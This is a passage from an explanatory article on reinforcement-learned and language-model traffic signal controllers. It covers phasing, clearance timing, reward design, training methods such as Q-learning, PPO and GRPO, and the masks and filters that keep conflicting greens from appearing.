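# Safety of reinforcement-learned traffic signal controllers on real intersections

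## Traffic signals, signal controllers and reinforcement learning

A traffic signal controller is a roadside computer that sets which road users at an intersection get a green light and for how long. Most controllers follow rules and timings that engineers chose in advance. Researchers have also trained models for this task with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. These models range from small neural networks to language models with a few billion parameters, which take a text description of the traffic and output which road users get the next green light. The models learn almost entirely in simulation, and some now time signals on real streets.

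The safety of a reinforcement-learned signal controller depends only partly on the model. Even at an ordinary crossroads, the model cannot change some timings, and its output passes through other equipment before it reaches the lamps.

### An example intersection

Main Street runs east and west, and Oak Street crosses it north and south. Traffic keeps to the right and approaches at 30 miles per hour. Each approach has one lane for left turns and others for vehicles that go straight or turn right. The intersection is 70 feet wide in both directions.

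A movement is one permitted path through an intersection, such as the eastbound left turn from Main Street into Oak Street. Pedestrian crossings are movements too. Two movements conflict when their paths cross or merge, as with eastbound and southbound through traffic. American engineers use a standard numbering to keep conflicting movements apart. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval* assigns the main street 2 and 6 for through traffic and 1 and 5 for left turns, and the side street 4 and 8 for through traffic and 3 and 7 for left turns. Right turns normally share a number with the through traffic beside them, according to the University of Idaho's teaching notes *Whose Turn Is It?* (2012).

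| Street | Ring 1 | Ring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street | 1: westbound left | 5: eastbound left |
| Main Street | 2: eastbound through and right | 6: westbound through and right |
| Oak Street | 3: northbound left | 7: southbound left |
| Oak Street | 4: southbound through and right | 8: northbound through and right |

Engineers call this the ring-and-barrier scheme. A ring is a sequence of numbered movements that get a green one at a time. The barrier separates Main Street's movements from Oak Street's, and both rings must cross it at the same moment. One movement from each ring may be green at any time, provided both belong to the same street. Eastbound and westbound through traffic (2 and 6) can therefore run together, and so can the two Main Street left turns (1 and 5), but 2 can never run with 4. Of the 28 possible pairs, the scheme allows eight.

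Research on learned controllers usually defines a phase as a set of movements that receive green together. The pair 2 and 6 is one phase, and 1 and 5 is another. American manuals instead call each numbered unit a phase, so their "eight-phase" intersection has eight numbered units. It also happens to have eight permitted pairs. British engineers call the set a "stage".

Even when each pair of greens is permitted, switching from one pair to another can be dangerous. Many intersections allow permissive left turns, which drivers make on an ordinary green light after yielding to oncoming traffic. Suppose phases 2 and 6 are green and an eastbound driver is waiting in the middle of the intersection for a gap. The controller ends 2 and starts 1, leaving 6 green. The driver sees yellow, assumes oncoming drivers do too, and turns in front of vehicles that still have a green light. The Federal Highway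 Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) calls this the "yellow trap" and says it can be prevented by restricting the order of phases or giving the left turn its own display. Main Street and Oak Street avoid the trap by allowing only protected left turns, which drivers make on a green arrow with no conflicting traffic. At intersections without these safeguards, a learned controller that can pick phases in any order could create the trap.

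### Minimum green and clearance

Minimum green is the shortest time a phase must stay green once it has started. Drivers need time to react to the green and expect it to last, so a minimum that is too short raises the risk of rear-end crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists typical values of 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn.

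Pedestrians usually need longer than that. At 3.5 feet per second, a person takes 20 seconds to cross 70 feet, and the walk signal typically runs for 7 seconds before that crossing time begins. People cross Main Street while Oak Street has a green light, so that green may have to last 27 seconds for one pedestrian, even if only one car is waiting on Oak Street. Some agencies let the last part of the crossing run into the yellow and red, which shortens the green to about 22 seconds. If there is a push button, the longer green comes only when somebody presses it. Where there is no button and people are likely to cross, every green has to be that long.

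The clearance interval is the yellow and all-red time between one phase and a conflicting one. On level ground, the formula in the Federal Highway Administration manual reduces to two parts:

yellow = t + v / 2a

red = (W + L) / v

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the width of the intersection and L the length of a vehicle. The usual values are 1 second for t, 10 feet per second squared for a, and 20 feet for L. Thirty miles per hour is about 44 feet per second, so the example intersection needs 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of red, or 5.2 seconds in all. A 4 percent downhill slope would add 0.4 seconds. Practice varies between countries, and Great Britain fixes its amber at three seconds, according to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *General Principles of Traffic Control by Light Signals* (2006).

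Engineers disagree about how much good the all-red part of the interval does. A Minnesota study cited in the manual found fewer crashes in the first year or so after agencies introduced it, but no lasting reduction. The formula sets the interval from speed, width and braking, so queue length is no reason for a controller to change it. However, a controller designed to shorten queues can lose less time by switching less often, because the example intersection, with four phases in a cycle, spends about 21 seconds of every cycle on yellow and all-red.

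### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control runs a preset timetable of phases without measuring traffic, often with separate plans for the morning peak, midday and night. It is the cheapest kind of control to build, and detector failures cannot disrupt it. However, its plans become less effective as traffic patterns change. The British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) puts the loss at about 3% a year and cites an estimate that updating Toronto's plans would have taken 30 person-years of work.

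Actuated control uses vehicle detectors at the intersection. A vehicle on a detector places a call, which is a request for green. The controller extends a green while vehicles keep arriving, ends it when the gap between them exceeds a set time, and skips any phase without a call. If no such gap occurs and there is a call for another phase, the controller ends the green at a set maximum, typically 40 to 60 seconds for through traffic on a main road. In semi-actuated control, only the minor movements have detectors, and the main street stays green until there is a call.

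The maximum green also limits the effect of a common fault. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a broken detector normally registers a vehicle all the time, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle. This delays drivers, but every other phase still gets its turn. Engineers know about this failure in advance and can quantify its effect.

Adaptive control uses detector data to keep adjusting signal timings across a network. The two best-known systems both change the split (each phase's share of the green time), the cycle time (the length of a full round of phases) and the offset (the delay between the start of green at neighbouring intersections).

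SCOOT, which the UK's Transport Research Laboratory developed with signal manufacturers, normally places its detectors at the upstream end of each road, well before the stop line. A central computer uses the readings to predict delays and stops, and tests small changes against the prediction. It may move each phase change by 1 to 4 seconds and, once a cycle, shift an intersection's offset by 4 seconds. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when cycle times are rising quickly, it may lengthen or shorten the cycle by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, aiming to hold the most heavily loaded intersection in the group at 90% of capacity. The original report, *SCOOT* (1981), described the method as one of "frequent, small increments".

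SCATS, from New South Wales, uses detectors at the stop line to count vehicles in each lane and measure traffic density. The central computer receives these figures at the end of every green, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. SCATS then tries to equalise the degree of saturation, roughly how fully traffic uses its green time, between conflicting approaches. Staff set its operating limits, including the maximum cycle length, according to an engineer's account in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* from AITPM, an Australian body for traffic professionals.

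Both systems are widely used. The Transport for NSW page *Who We Are* lists more than 65,000 SCATS intersections in 33 countries, and TRL Software's *SCOOT* page claims that SCOOT is used in over 350 towns and cities. The current version, SCOOT 8AI, adds AI-based prediction. The 1999 leaflet estimates that SCOOT cuts delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed-time plans and by 20% compared with typical ones. In Toronto, the reduction reached 61% when crowds were leaving a baseball game. The leaflet was meant to encourage towns to buy or extend SCOOT, and its surveys date from the 1980s and 1990s, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, outperforming an old fixed-time plan does not show that a learned controller outperforms the systems many cities already have.

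Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that central systems need more communication and computing as the network grows, and that one central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area. This is one reason for interest in methods that set the signals at each intersection locally.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is the simplest of these methods to write down, and the one that researchers most often set beside learned controllers. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. The idea came from radio networks, where each node sends data along the link with the greatest backlog relative to the next node, and two research groups carried it over to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. In full, the controller first computes a weight for every movement from road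 l to road m:

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) · x(m,p)

The term x(l,m) is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. The sum runs over every road p that vehicles can take after m, and r(m,p) is the share of them that take it. The pressure of a phase adds up the weights of its movements, each multiplied by its saturation flow c(l,m), the rate at which a standing queue drains on green:

P(phase) = Σ c(l,m) · w(l,m)

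If all saturation flows are equal and each movement feeds one downstream queue, the ranking of phases depends only on the upstream queue minus the downstream queue. For example, if 12 vehicles are waiting on Main Street for the through phase and 9 are standing on the roads they would enter, the difference is 3. If 7 are waiting on Oak Street with 1 ahead, the difference is 6.

Main Street: 12 − 9 = 3

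Oak Street: 7 − 1 = 6

Oak Street gets the green although its queue is shorter, because its vehicles have room on the road ahead. Releasing Main Street would mostly move a queue from one block to the next. If five vehicles then leave Oak Street and join the queue ahead of them while nothing else moves, Oak Street's pressure falls to 2 − 6 = −4 and Main Street's stays at 3, so Main Street gets the green at the next decision.

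If any controller can keep the queues in a network from growing without limit, max-pressure control is mathematically guaranteed to do so too, without a forecast of demand. But the proof relies on assumptions that don't hold on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues list them: vehicles reach the next queue instantly, queues take up no space, every turning movement has its own queue, and the share of drivers making each turn never changes. On a real block, a queue that fills the road blocks the intersection behind it. The formula also has no term for how long anybody has waited.

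The name "max-pressure" covers several different rules, so comparisons can mislead unless a study specifies which one it tested against. *sumoITScontrol* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2026) provides ready-made controllers for use as reference points in simulation. Its max-pressure versions count only the vehicles waiting upstream. With the numbers above, that rule would compare 12 with 7 and give Main Street the green. One version keeps a fixed order of phases and divides the green time in proportion to pressure. The other is acyclic, meaning that any phase may follow any other, within minimum and maximum green times.

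### Reinforcement learning

With max-pressure control a person writes the rule. With reinforcement learning a person writes the score, and the rule comes out of training.

In reinforcement learning, the state is what the controller observes when it makes a decision, such as the queue for each numbered movement and the current phase. The action is the controller's choice, commonly which phase to show for the next few seconds. The reward is the number the controller is trained to maximise, usually the negative of queue length or delay. With 12 vehicles waiting on Main Street and 7 on Oak Street, the reward for that step could be −19. The policy is the learned mapping from states to actions.

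Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and staying with the present phase would bring rewards of −19, −20 and −22 over three steps. Switching would bring −21, −17 and −13, because the clearance interval delays all traffic at first and the long queue then drains. The discounted totals are about −54.8 for staying and −46.8 for switching, so training pushes the policy towards switching even though its first step is worse. Max-pressure control cannot trade a loss now for a later gain in this way, because it uses only the current queues.

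The reward also limits what training can teach. If it counts only waiting vehicles, a near-collision costs the policy nothing.

A policy is close to random at the start of training and improves by making mistakes, which would be too dangerous with real drivers. Training on real traffic would also be slow. A controller that chooses a phase every ten seconds makes 360 choices an hour, so 100,000 practice choices, a modest number for reinforcement learning, would take more than eleven days of continuous traffic. Training therefore happens in simulators, which can replay the same rush hour thousands of times. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source program that models individual vehicles as they follow one another, change lanes and set off at partly random times. CityFlow, released in 2019, is a faster simulator built for reinforcement learning on city-sized networks.

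Riehl and colleagues found that performance scores vary substantially from run to run because of randomness in the simulator. They criticize many published studies for reporting a single run, since a small improvement may then be due to chance. They left reinforcement learning out of their own collection because its results depend heavily on how researchers train and tune it for a particular scenario. This dependence raises the question of how a trained controller performs when the scenario changes. Zero-shot transfer means using a trained controller, without retraining, on a road network or event it was not trained on.

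### From the detector to the lamp

A detector, most often a loop of wire in the road surface, sends a signal to the controller, which sits in a weatherproof roadside cabinet. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the current American reference, describes a continuous loop in which road users set off detectors, the controller changes the displays according to timings that an engineer has entered, and road users respond to the displays. The controller runs on 12 or 24 volts of direct current, and American signals use 120 volts of alternating current, so it cannot power the lamps directly and instead operates them through devices called load switches. The cabinet also houses a conflict monitor, separate hardware that forces a safe state if conflicting greens appear.

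Many intersections also have a link to a control centre, where staff can see the state of the signals and change their timings. The 1999 leaflet describes how SCOOT's central computer sends instructions over dedicated telephone lines, and the roadside equipment replies that it has accepted them or reports a fault. Even adaptive systems leave many timing parameters to the local controller, according to the National Academies. A learned policy may run on a server in the control centre or on an edge device, a small computer at or near the intersection.

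The operator is the traffic engineer, control-room worker or police officer responsible for the signals. Choosing the next green is a very small part of the job. Before setting timings, an engineer visits the intersection, counts vehicles and pedestrians at different hours, looks at the crash history and decides whose delay matters most, because smoother traffic on a main road generally means a longer wait for people crossing it. When a road runs through two cities, they have to agree on shared values. The National Academies want retiming to be continual work, but it competes with everything else a small department has to do.

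Control-room staff deal with faults, roadworks and events. SCOOT does not need an operator's full-time attention, and its fault system can alert a maintenance contractor when the control room is unstaffed. Staff can give extra weight to a bus route, or hold traffic at the edge of a crowded centre, where a queue does less harm. In some towns, a button in the fire station triggers a sequence of green signals along a fixed route. Much of the work is clerical. In its guidance on retiming, the Federal Highway Administration warns that entering new values by hand can cause significant errors, and asks engineers to check that the controller's timings match the ones they calculated.

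## How learned controllers choose the next green

Small neural networks compute a score for each phase from a list of numbers and use the scores to choose the next one. Language-model controllers write out their reasoning and then name a phase. With both types, how the controller treats a quiet side street depends largely on how the reward is defined.

### One decision by a small neural network

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for an intersection much like Main Street and Oak Street. The controller's state lists the number of vehicles in each approach lane, then the seconds of green so far for each numbered phase, or zero if that phase is not green. Their main street has three lanes in each direction and their side street has two, so the state has ten lane counts, along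 with eight phase entries. They assume that the counts come from video detectors or connected vehicles rather than ordinary wire loops, which register only the vehicles that pass over them.

The 18 numbers go through three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units and come out as eight scores, one for each permitted pair of phases. The network has about 45,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards. The program first gives a very large negative score to any pair that is unavailable at that moment, for instance because a minimum green is still running. Researchers call this step invalid action masking. The program then turns the scores into probabilities, which leaves the unavailable pairs with a probability of practically zero, and picks a pair.

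Kwesiga and colleagues have the network choose again as soon as either ring is free to change. Most studies instead use a fixed time step between decisions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compared steps of 5 and 10 seconds, found no significant difference and used 10.

In controllers trained with deep Q-learning, each phase's score is a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the controller shows that phase now. The controller chooses the phase with the highest Q-value. CoLight (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a widely used controller of this type, receives the current phase and the number of vehicles on each lane as input.

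### A long queue against one waiting car

CoLight uses the usual reward, minus the total queue:

r = −Σ u(l)

Here u(l) is the queue on approach lane l. Suppose 14 vehicles are waiting on Main Street and one car on Oak Street. Four more vehicles reach Main Street each step, and no more reach Oak Street. One step of green clears up to eight vehicles from Main Street or the single car from Oak Street. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores the time lost in changing phases.

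Green for Main Street: 14 + 4 − 8 = 10 left, plus 1 on Oak Street, so r = −11

Green for Oak Street: 14 + 4 = 18 left, plus 0 on Oak Street, so r = −18

Main Street gets four greens in a row, which clear its queue. Another green for Main Street would then leave only the Oak Street car waiting, for a reward of −1. A green for Oak Street would leave four new arrivals waiting on Main Street, for a reward of −4, and the next Main Street green would clear them. A controller that considered only the immediate reward would therefore hold the Oak Street car at red forever.

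Whether a controller that looks further ahead does better depends on the discount γ:

Never serve Oak Street: −1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ)

Serve it now: −4

Oak Street gets a green only if the discount γ is above 0.75. Yu (2026), in *DGLight*, trained a copy of CoLight with a discount of 0.8, which makes the total −5 for endless waiting and −4 for serving Oak Street, so the car narrowly gets its green. If six vehicles reached Main Street in each step instead of four, the total for serving Oak Street would be about −10.5, and the same controller would never serve it. Kwesiga and colleagues use 0.99, which makes the total for endless waiting −100, so the car gets its green with either four or six vehicles per step.

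A trained network only approximates these sums, but the example shows how much can depend on a setting that looks purely technical. This reward also has no term for how long the car has waited, so the penalty for its tenth step at red is no larger than for its first. An actuated controller would have ended Main Street's green when it reached the maximum green time.

### The training loop

Yu's settings for CoLight show how deep Q-learning proceeds. At each step the program reads the state and usually picks the phase with the highest Q-value. Sometimes it picks a phase at random, because otherwise it would never find out where the other phases lead. The share of random choices starts at 80% and shrinks round by round to 20%. The simulator then moves the traffic forward, and the program stores the state, the phase, the reward and the next state in a memory of 12,000 records. After each round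 it draws 3,000 records from the memory and computes a target for each:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

Suppose the network valued a Main Street green at −30. The reward was −11, and the best Q-value in the next state is −15. The target is −11 + 0.8 × (−15) = −23, so the program adjusts the weights to move the estimate from −30 towards −23. The program takes the next-state value from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every five rounds. Using the older copy keeps the target steady while the weights change.

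Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Kwesiga and colleagues chose, trains two networks. The actor gives each phase a probability, and the critic estimates V, the total reward still to come from a given state. Their difference from the outcome is the advantage, which measures how much better a step went than the critic had predicted:

advantage = r + γ V(next state) − V(state)

With the same numbers and a discount of 0.99, the advantage is −11 − 14.85 + 30, or about +4.2. Because it is positive, the program raises the probability of that phase in that state. PPO limits how far one round of training can move the policy, so a single lucky run cannot overturn everything the network has learned. Kwesiga and colleagues set the limit at 20%, so if a phase has a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 earns no further credit.

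### What neighbouring intersections share

A green at one intersection sends vehicles to the next, so a controller that responds only to its own queues can worsen congestion there. Nguyen and colleagues compared several designs, including independent deep Q-learning, in which each intersection's controller trains its own network and exchanges nothing with the others.

*Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) presents MPLight, a controller that borrows from max-pressure control. Its state is the current phase and the pressure of 12 movements. Its reward is minus the pressure of the whole intersection, where pressure is the difference between the queues on the roads leading in and on the roads leading out. In the paper's worked example, 12 vehicles are queuing to enter and 4 on the exits, so the reward is −8. The example uses the absolute value of the difference. Without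 it, the controller would get a positive reward when the approaches were empty and the exits were jammed.

Each MPLight controller gets some information about its neighbours from the downstream queues, without any messages between them. All intersections share one set of weights and one memory of past experience, so what the system learns at one intersection applies at all the others. This let Chen and colleagues run 2,510 simulated signals in Manhattan. However, MPLight only partly resembles max-pressure control. Al Asif and colleagues point out that pressure guides the training of such controllers, but the learned policy generally picks the phase once in use. The mathematical guarantee for max-pressure control covers the rule itself and does not automatically extend to a network trained on the same quantity.

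CoLight passes information between intersections directly. It condenses each intersection's state into 32 numbers, a step that needs only 1,088 weights according to *TinyLight* (2022), a study of controllers for very small devices. It then computes a relevance score for every nearby intersection and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network adds up the condensed states in those proportions and computes its Q-values from the result. On a one-way avenue in New York, the trained network gave larger shares to upstream intersections, where the traffic was coming from, than to downstream ones. CoLight performed best when it combined five intersections, counting its own, and more neighbours made training slower.

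FMA2C, another design in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, adds a manager network for each region that sets a desired direction of flow. The controllers at the intersections also receive their neighbours' states and current phase probabilities.

| Controller | State | Reward | Information from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Kwesiga and colleagues) | Vehicles per lane, elapsed green | Minus total delay | None, single intersection |
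| Independent deep Q-learning | Moving and stopped vehicles, waiting times and speeds per lane, current signal | Reduction in accumulated delay | None |
| MPLight | Current phase, pressure of 12 movements | Minus pressure | Queues on exit roads |
| CoLight | Current phase, vehicles per lane | Minus total queue | Weighted summary of nearby states |
| FMA2C | Approaching vehicles, wait of the first vehicle per lane | Penalty for congestion and waiting time | Neighbours' states and phase probabilities, regional goal |

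None of these rewards includes a term for near-collisions or pedestrians. FMA2C's reward does include waiting time, so the Oak Street car would count for more the longer it waited.

### One decision by a language model

In *LLMLight*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to let a language model choose phases directly. They gave the model vehicle counts as text, with advice to favour long queues and pay less attention to distant vehicles, and it reasoned in writing before picking a phase. They then trained a cheaper model to imitate only the GPT-4 answers that a trained Q-network also ranked best, and refined it using the network's scores.

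Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Traffic-R1* that a model trained by imitation inherits its teacher's limits. Their controller has 3 billion parameters and is built on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba. They published the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The input to Traffic-R1 starts with a short description of the intersection, then lists the permitted lanes for each of four phases, along with the vehicles queuing and the vehicles approaching in three segments of road. The sample input that Zou and colleagues print has three vehicles queuing in the east–west through lanes, one in each pair of left-turn lanes and none in the north–south through lanes. The input ends with instructions to choose only from the listed phases, write the reasoning between two markers and put the final choice in a box, where a program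 can find it. In simulation, the chosen phase runs for 15 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red, so the model does not set the length of the green or the clearance interval.

At Main Street and Oak Street, the four phases would be 2 and 6, 4 and 8, 1 and 5, and 3 and 7. The ring-and-barrier scheme allows four more pairs, such as 2 and 5, which serves eastbound through and left-turn traffic together. Traffic-R1 cannot choose those pairs, even when nearly all the traffic comes from the east or the west. The traffic counts in its input also don't show how long anyone has waited.

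Controllers at neighbouring intersections exchange written messages. The system divides the intersections like the squares of a chessboard, so that every neighbour of a "white" intersection is "black". The white controllers choose their phases first and send messages to neighbours within 2 kilometres. The black controllers read these messages before choosing their own phases, then reply. When Zou and colleagues switched the messages off, performance fell little in ordinary traffic but more on tasks that required several intersections to coordinate.

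### First stage: matching the experts

Zou and colleagues trained Traffic-R1 in two stages. For the first stage, they built a set of 3,000 traffic situations, each labelled with one correct phase. They generated a phase for each situation with a base model, tested it in the SUMO simulator, and had two traffic-control experts from a group of eleven review it and correct it if they disagreed. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but reviewers who see a reasonable suggestion first may accept it when they would otherwise have chosen a different phase.

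The labels contain no reasoning. The model has to produce its own, and the reward considers only two things:

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × format

The accuracy reward is 1 if the model picks the expert's phase and 0 otherwise, so a sensible second choice earns no more than a very poor one. The format reward is 1 if the answer follows the required layout exactly.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. Instead, the model answers the same situation several times, and the program compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer j in a group of k answers is its reward minus the group's average:

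A(j) = r(j) − (r(1) + … + r(k)) / k

For example, a model might give four answers to the same traffic situation, scored with weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format. Two answers have the right phase and format and score 1.0, one has the wrong phase in the right format and scores 0.1, and one gets both wrong and scores 0. The average is 0.525, so the advantages are +0.475, +0.475, −0.425 and −0.525. Training makes every word of the first two answers more likely and every word of the others less likely. If all four answers had matched the expert, the advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from that situation. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the group's scores, but the published formula for Traffic-R1 only subtracts the average.

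Another term penalises the model for diverging too far from a reference copy of itself. Zou and colleagues say this preserves the general language ability that small models often lose in specialised training.

Expert labels could in principle teach a controller things that a queue count leaves out, such as fairness to side streets. But the training text describes only vehicle numbers, so the model could learn whatever else the experts knew about a situation only through patterns in those numbers.

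*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates its labels without experts. It simulates every available phase from the same starting point and labels the one with the best traffic result, such as the shortest average queue, as the correct choice. This is easier to repeat for thousands of situations than expert labeling, but it brings back the queue-based objective.

### Second stage: one score for many decisions

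In the second stage Traffic-R1 controls a simulated grid of four by four intersections, 300 metres apart, with up to 8,000 randomly generated vehicles in an hour. No expert labels these decisions. After a series of steps, the program computes one reward R from the queues and waiting times across the run and divides it evenly over the T steps:

r = R / T

Zou and colleagues chose this method because training on a whole run as one long text would need far more memory, and the important observations would be a small part of that text.

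Dividing a run's total reward equally among its steps makes it harder to work out which decision caused which result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose two runs of ten steps start from the same traffic and end with total rewards of −600 and −800. Each step of the better run receives −60 and each step of the worse one −80. The average is −70, so each decision in the better run has an advantage of +10 and each decision in the worse run −10. If the model gave a green to an empty road in step six of the better run, training makes that mistake more likely. On the grid of 16 intersections, ten steps contain 160 decisions, and a reward for the whole network does not separate their effects.

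Zou and colleagues describe this as a denser reward signal, but ten copies of one number contain no more information than their sum. The method can still work because poor decisions occur more often in poor runs, so much of the error averages out over enough training. In rare situations, however, a mistake may not occur often enough for averaging to correct it.

Yu criticises Traffic-R1 on this point and proposes DGLight as a remedy. In DGLight, a trained CoLight network scores every phase in every state, and the language model learns from those scores. Each decision then gets separate credit, but the language model also inherits any blind spots of CoLight, which learned from queues alone. Yu's published settings also give a score of exactly zero to an answer that names no valid phase. CoLight's rewards are never above zero, so its scores should not be either. Unless the code rescales the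 scores, a malformed answer would therefore count as better than almost any real phase.

Credit can also be misassigned within a single answer, because a reward for choosing the right phase strengthens all the reasoning that led to it, including any errors. Two of the five samples printed in Traffic-R1 are likely examples. They place "early queued" vehicles in the second road segment, although the input lists queuing vehicles separately from the segments. Both samples still choose the phase that lets an approaching emergency vehicle through.

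Zhao and colleagues planted errors in reasoning about 100 traffic states and found that a reward based only on the outcome pushed 22% of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction. Because they planted the errors, the figure doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Their method checks each claim in the reasoning, for example that one queue is longer than another, against the actual counts, and penalises any step that contradicts them. On one traffic dataset from Jinan, China, rewarding the steps as well as the outcome cut average travel time from 306 to 294 seconds.

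Zhao and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 using its released model weights because its official source code was not available at the time. Other researchers can therefore test the finished model but cannot repeat its training exactly.

### Language models on top of conventional control

Some researchers keep a conventional controller in charge of routine traffic and use a language model only to adjust it. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives three reasons for this. Language models are too slow for phase changes that must be decided within a second. They sometimes produce false statements, which could lead to a green for a blocked road. And a city that replaces its whole control system has to pay for new equipment at many intersections.

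In their design, the language model reads a description of an incident and changes the parameters of the controller below it, such as the saturation flow of a lane. Max-pressure control shows how this could work. Suppose the difference between upstream and downstream queues is 8 on Main Street and 6 on Oak Street, and both have the same saturation flow, so Main Street gets the green. A crash then closes one of Main Street's two through lanes, and the language model halves the street's saturation flow. This has the same effect on its pressure as reducing the queue difference to 4, so Oak Street gets the green. The language model never chooses a phase, and if it is slow to respond, the signals keep running on the old values.

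Other hybrids divide the work differently. In *SIGMA* (2026), a language model translates operators' written instructions into priorities for a small learned controller. Yu also describes a system in which a language model helps train a small network but is not used when that network runs on the road.

Zou and colleagues argue against such combinations because the extra queries take time and computing power but do little for everyday signal timing. Yu adds that a hybrid keeps the weaknesses of its learned controller. However, whether the delay matters depends on how a city uses the model. In its street trial, Traffic-R1 mostly drafted the next day's timings for experts to approve, and a delay of a second or two doesn't affect that work.

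## How conflicting greens are prevented when a model is in charge

A policy's output, whether a set of scores or a line of text, passes through several checks before any lamp changes. Suppose eastbound through traffic on Main Street (phase 2) has been green for 20 seconds. Westbound through traffic (phase 6) has been green for only 4 seconds, because the eastbound left turn (phase 5) ran first. The minimum green for both through phases is 10 seconds. A queue has built up on Oak Street, and a network like the one Kwesiga and colleagues trained is about to choose again.

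### Masking forbidden choices

The network has outputs only for the eight permitted pairs, so no error in its weights can make it select any of the other 20, such as 2 with 4. A language model can write any text, so a program has to check its answer against the list of approved phases and use a default, such as keeping the current green, if the answer isn't on the list.

Some permitted pairs are still unavailable at a given moment. Phase 6 has 6 seconds of its minimum green left, which rules out every pair that does not include it. The controller can either keep phases 2 and 6 green or replace phase 2 with phase 1, the westbound left turn.

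Action masking enforces this by replacing the other six scores with a very large negative number before the program turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

With invented scores, the result looks like this:

| Pair | Network's score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 (Oak Street through) | 3.0 | 57.0% | 0% |
| 2 and 6 (no change) | 1.5 | 12.7% | 73.1% |
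| 1 and 6 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Five other pairs | 0.2 to 1.0 | 25.6% | 0% |

There is nothing wrong with the network's preference for Oak Street, which has the queue. It is just six seconds too early.

The score that replaces a forbidden phase's own score must be negative enough to keep the program from choosing that phase. A score of −1,000,000,000 gives a probability of exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. With −10, the program would pick a forbidden phase about once in 22,500 decisions like this one, or every two and a half days at one decision every ten seconds. In deep Q-learning, the model's own scores are normally zero or less, so giving forbidden phases a score of zero would make them the most likely choice.

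A network trained with a mask gets no feedback on forbidden choices, so it does not learn to avoid them. The mask therefore has to be installed along with the network when it is used on a street.

Another method is to check the model's output with a filter, often called a shield. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026), a small forecasting network proposes an action and a language model accepts or changes it. A separate filter then enforces a minimum green of 10 seconds, a maximum of 45 and a yellow of 3. If the current green has lasted 25 seconds and the language model recommends 30 more, the filter can cut the extension to 20. It can also discard the recommendation and use the forecasting network's proposal instead, which is safe only if that proposal obeys the same limits.

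The language model's answer includes its own "safety check" line, but the filter does not rely on it. In simulation, Shi found no violations after filtering. A correctly written filter should produce that result whatever the model recommends, so the result is evidence about the filter and not about the model's judgment.

### Timings outside the model

Suppose the program picks phases 1 and 6. Phase 2 has to end, and the controller gives it 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of red before phase 1 turns green. The network does not set either duration. Kwesiga and colleagues treat a phase as active until its clearance interval ends, and the network cannot change a ring during its clearance interval or minimum green.

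Ending phase 2 while phase 6 stays green would be dangerous at an intersection with permissive left turns, because this sequence creates the yellow trap. The phase pairs before and after the change are both on the approved list, so a mask that checks only pairs and minimum greens would allow the change. To prevent it, the mask would also have to forbid certain changes from one permitted pair to another.

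Instead of controlling the lamps directly, a model on a separate computer can send requests to a conventional controller, which does the timing. NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), an older American standard known as TS 1, defines several suitable commands. A "hold" keeps the current green, a "force off" ends it, and an "omit" skips a phase. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' working draft of NTCIP 1202, a protocol for communicating with signal controllers, also provides for external control software. It lets a central computer disable the controller's link to that software and check when the software last sent data.

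Limits on long greens need separate attention because a hold in TS 1 retains the green for as long as it is active. A faulty model that never released its hold could keep Oak Street at red indefinitely unless the controller or a filter intervened. Kwesiga and colleagues list minimum greens, clearance intervals and the barrier as their constraints, but not a maximum green.

CENELEC's *Road traffic signal systems* (2011), the European standard EN 50556, separates data that directly affect road users' safety from data that can change without unacceptable danger. Only an "authorised event" may change the safety data. Clearance intervals and the table of conflicts clearly belong in that category, but a model's choice between two permitted phases probably does not. Under a note in the standard, data from an external source may sometimes count as authorised, so a city that connects a model needs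 to ensure that the connection cannot change clearance intervals or the conflict table.

### What the conflict monitor measures

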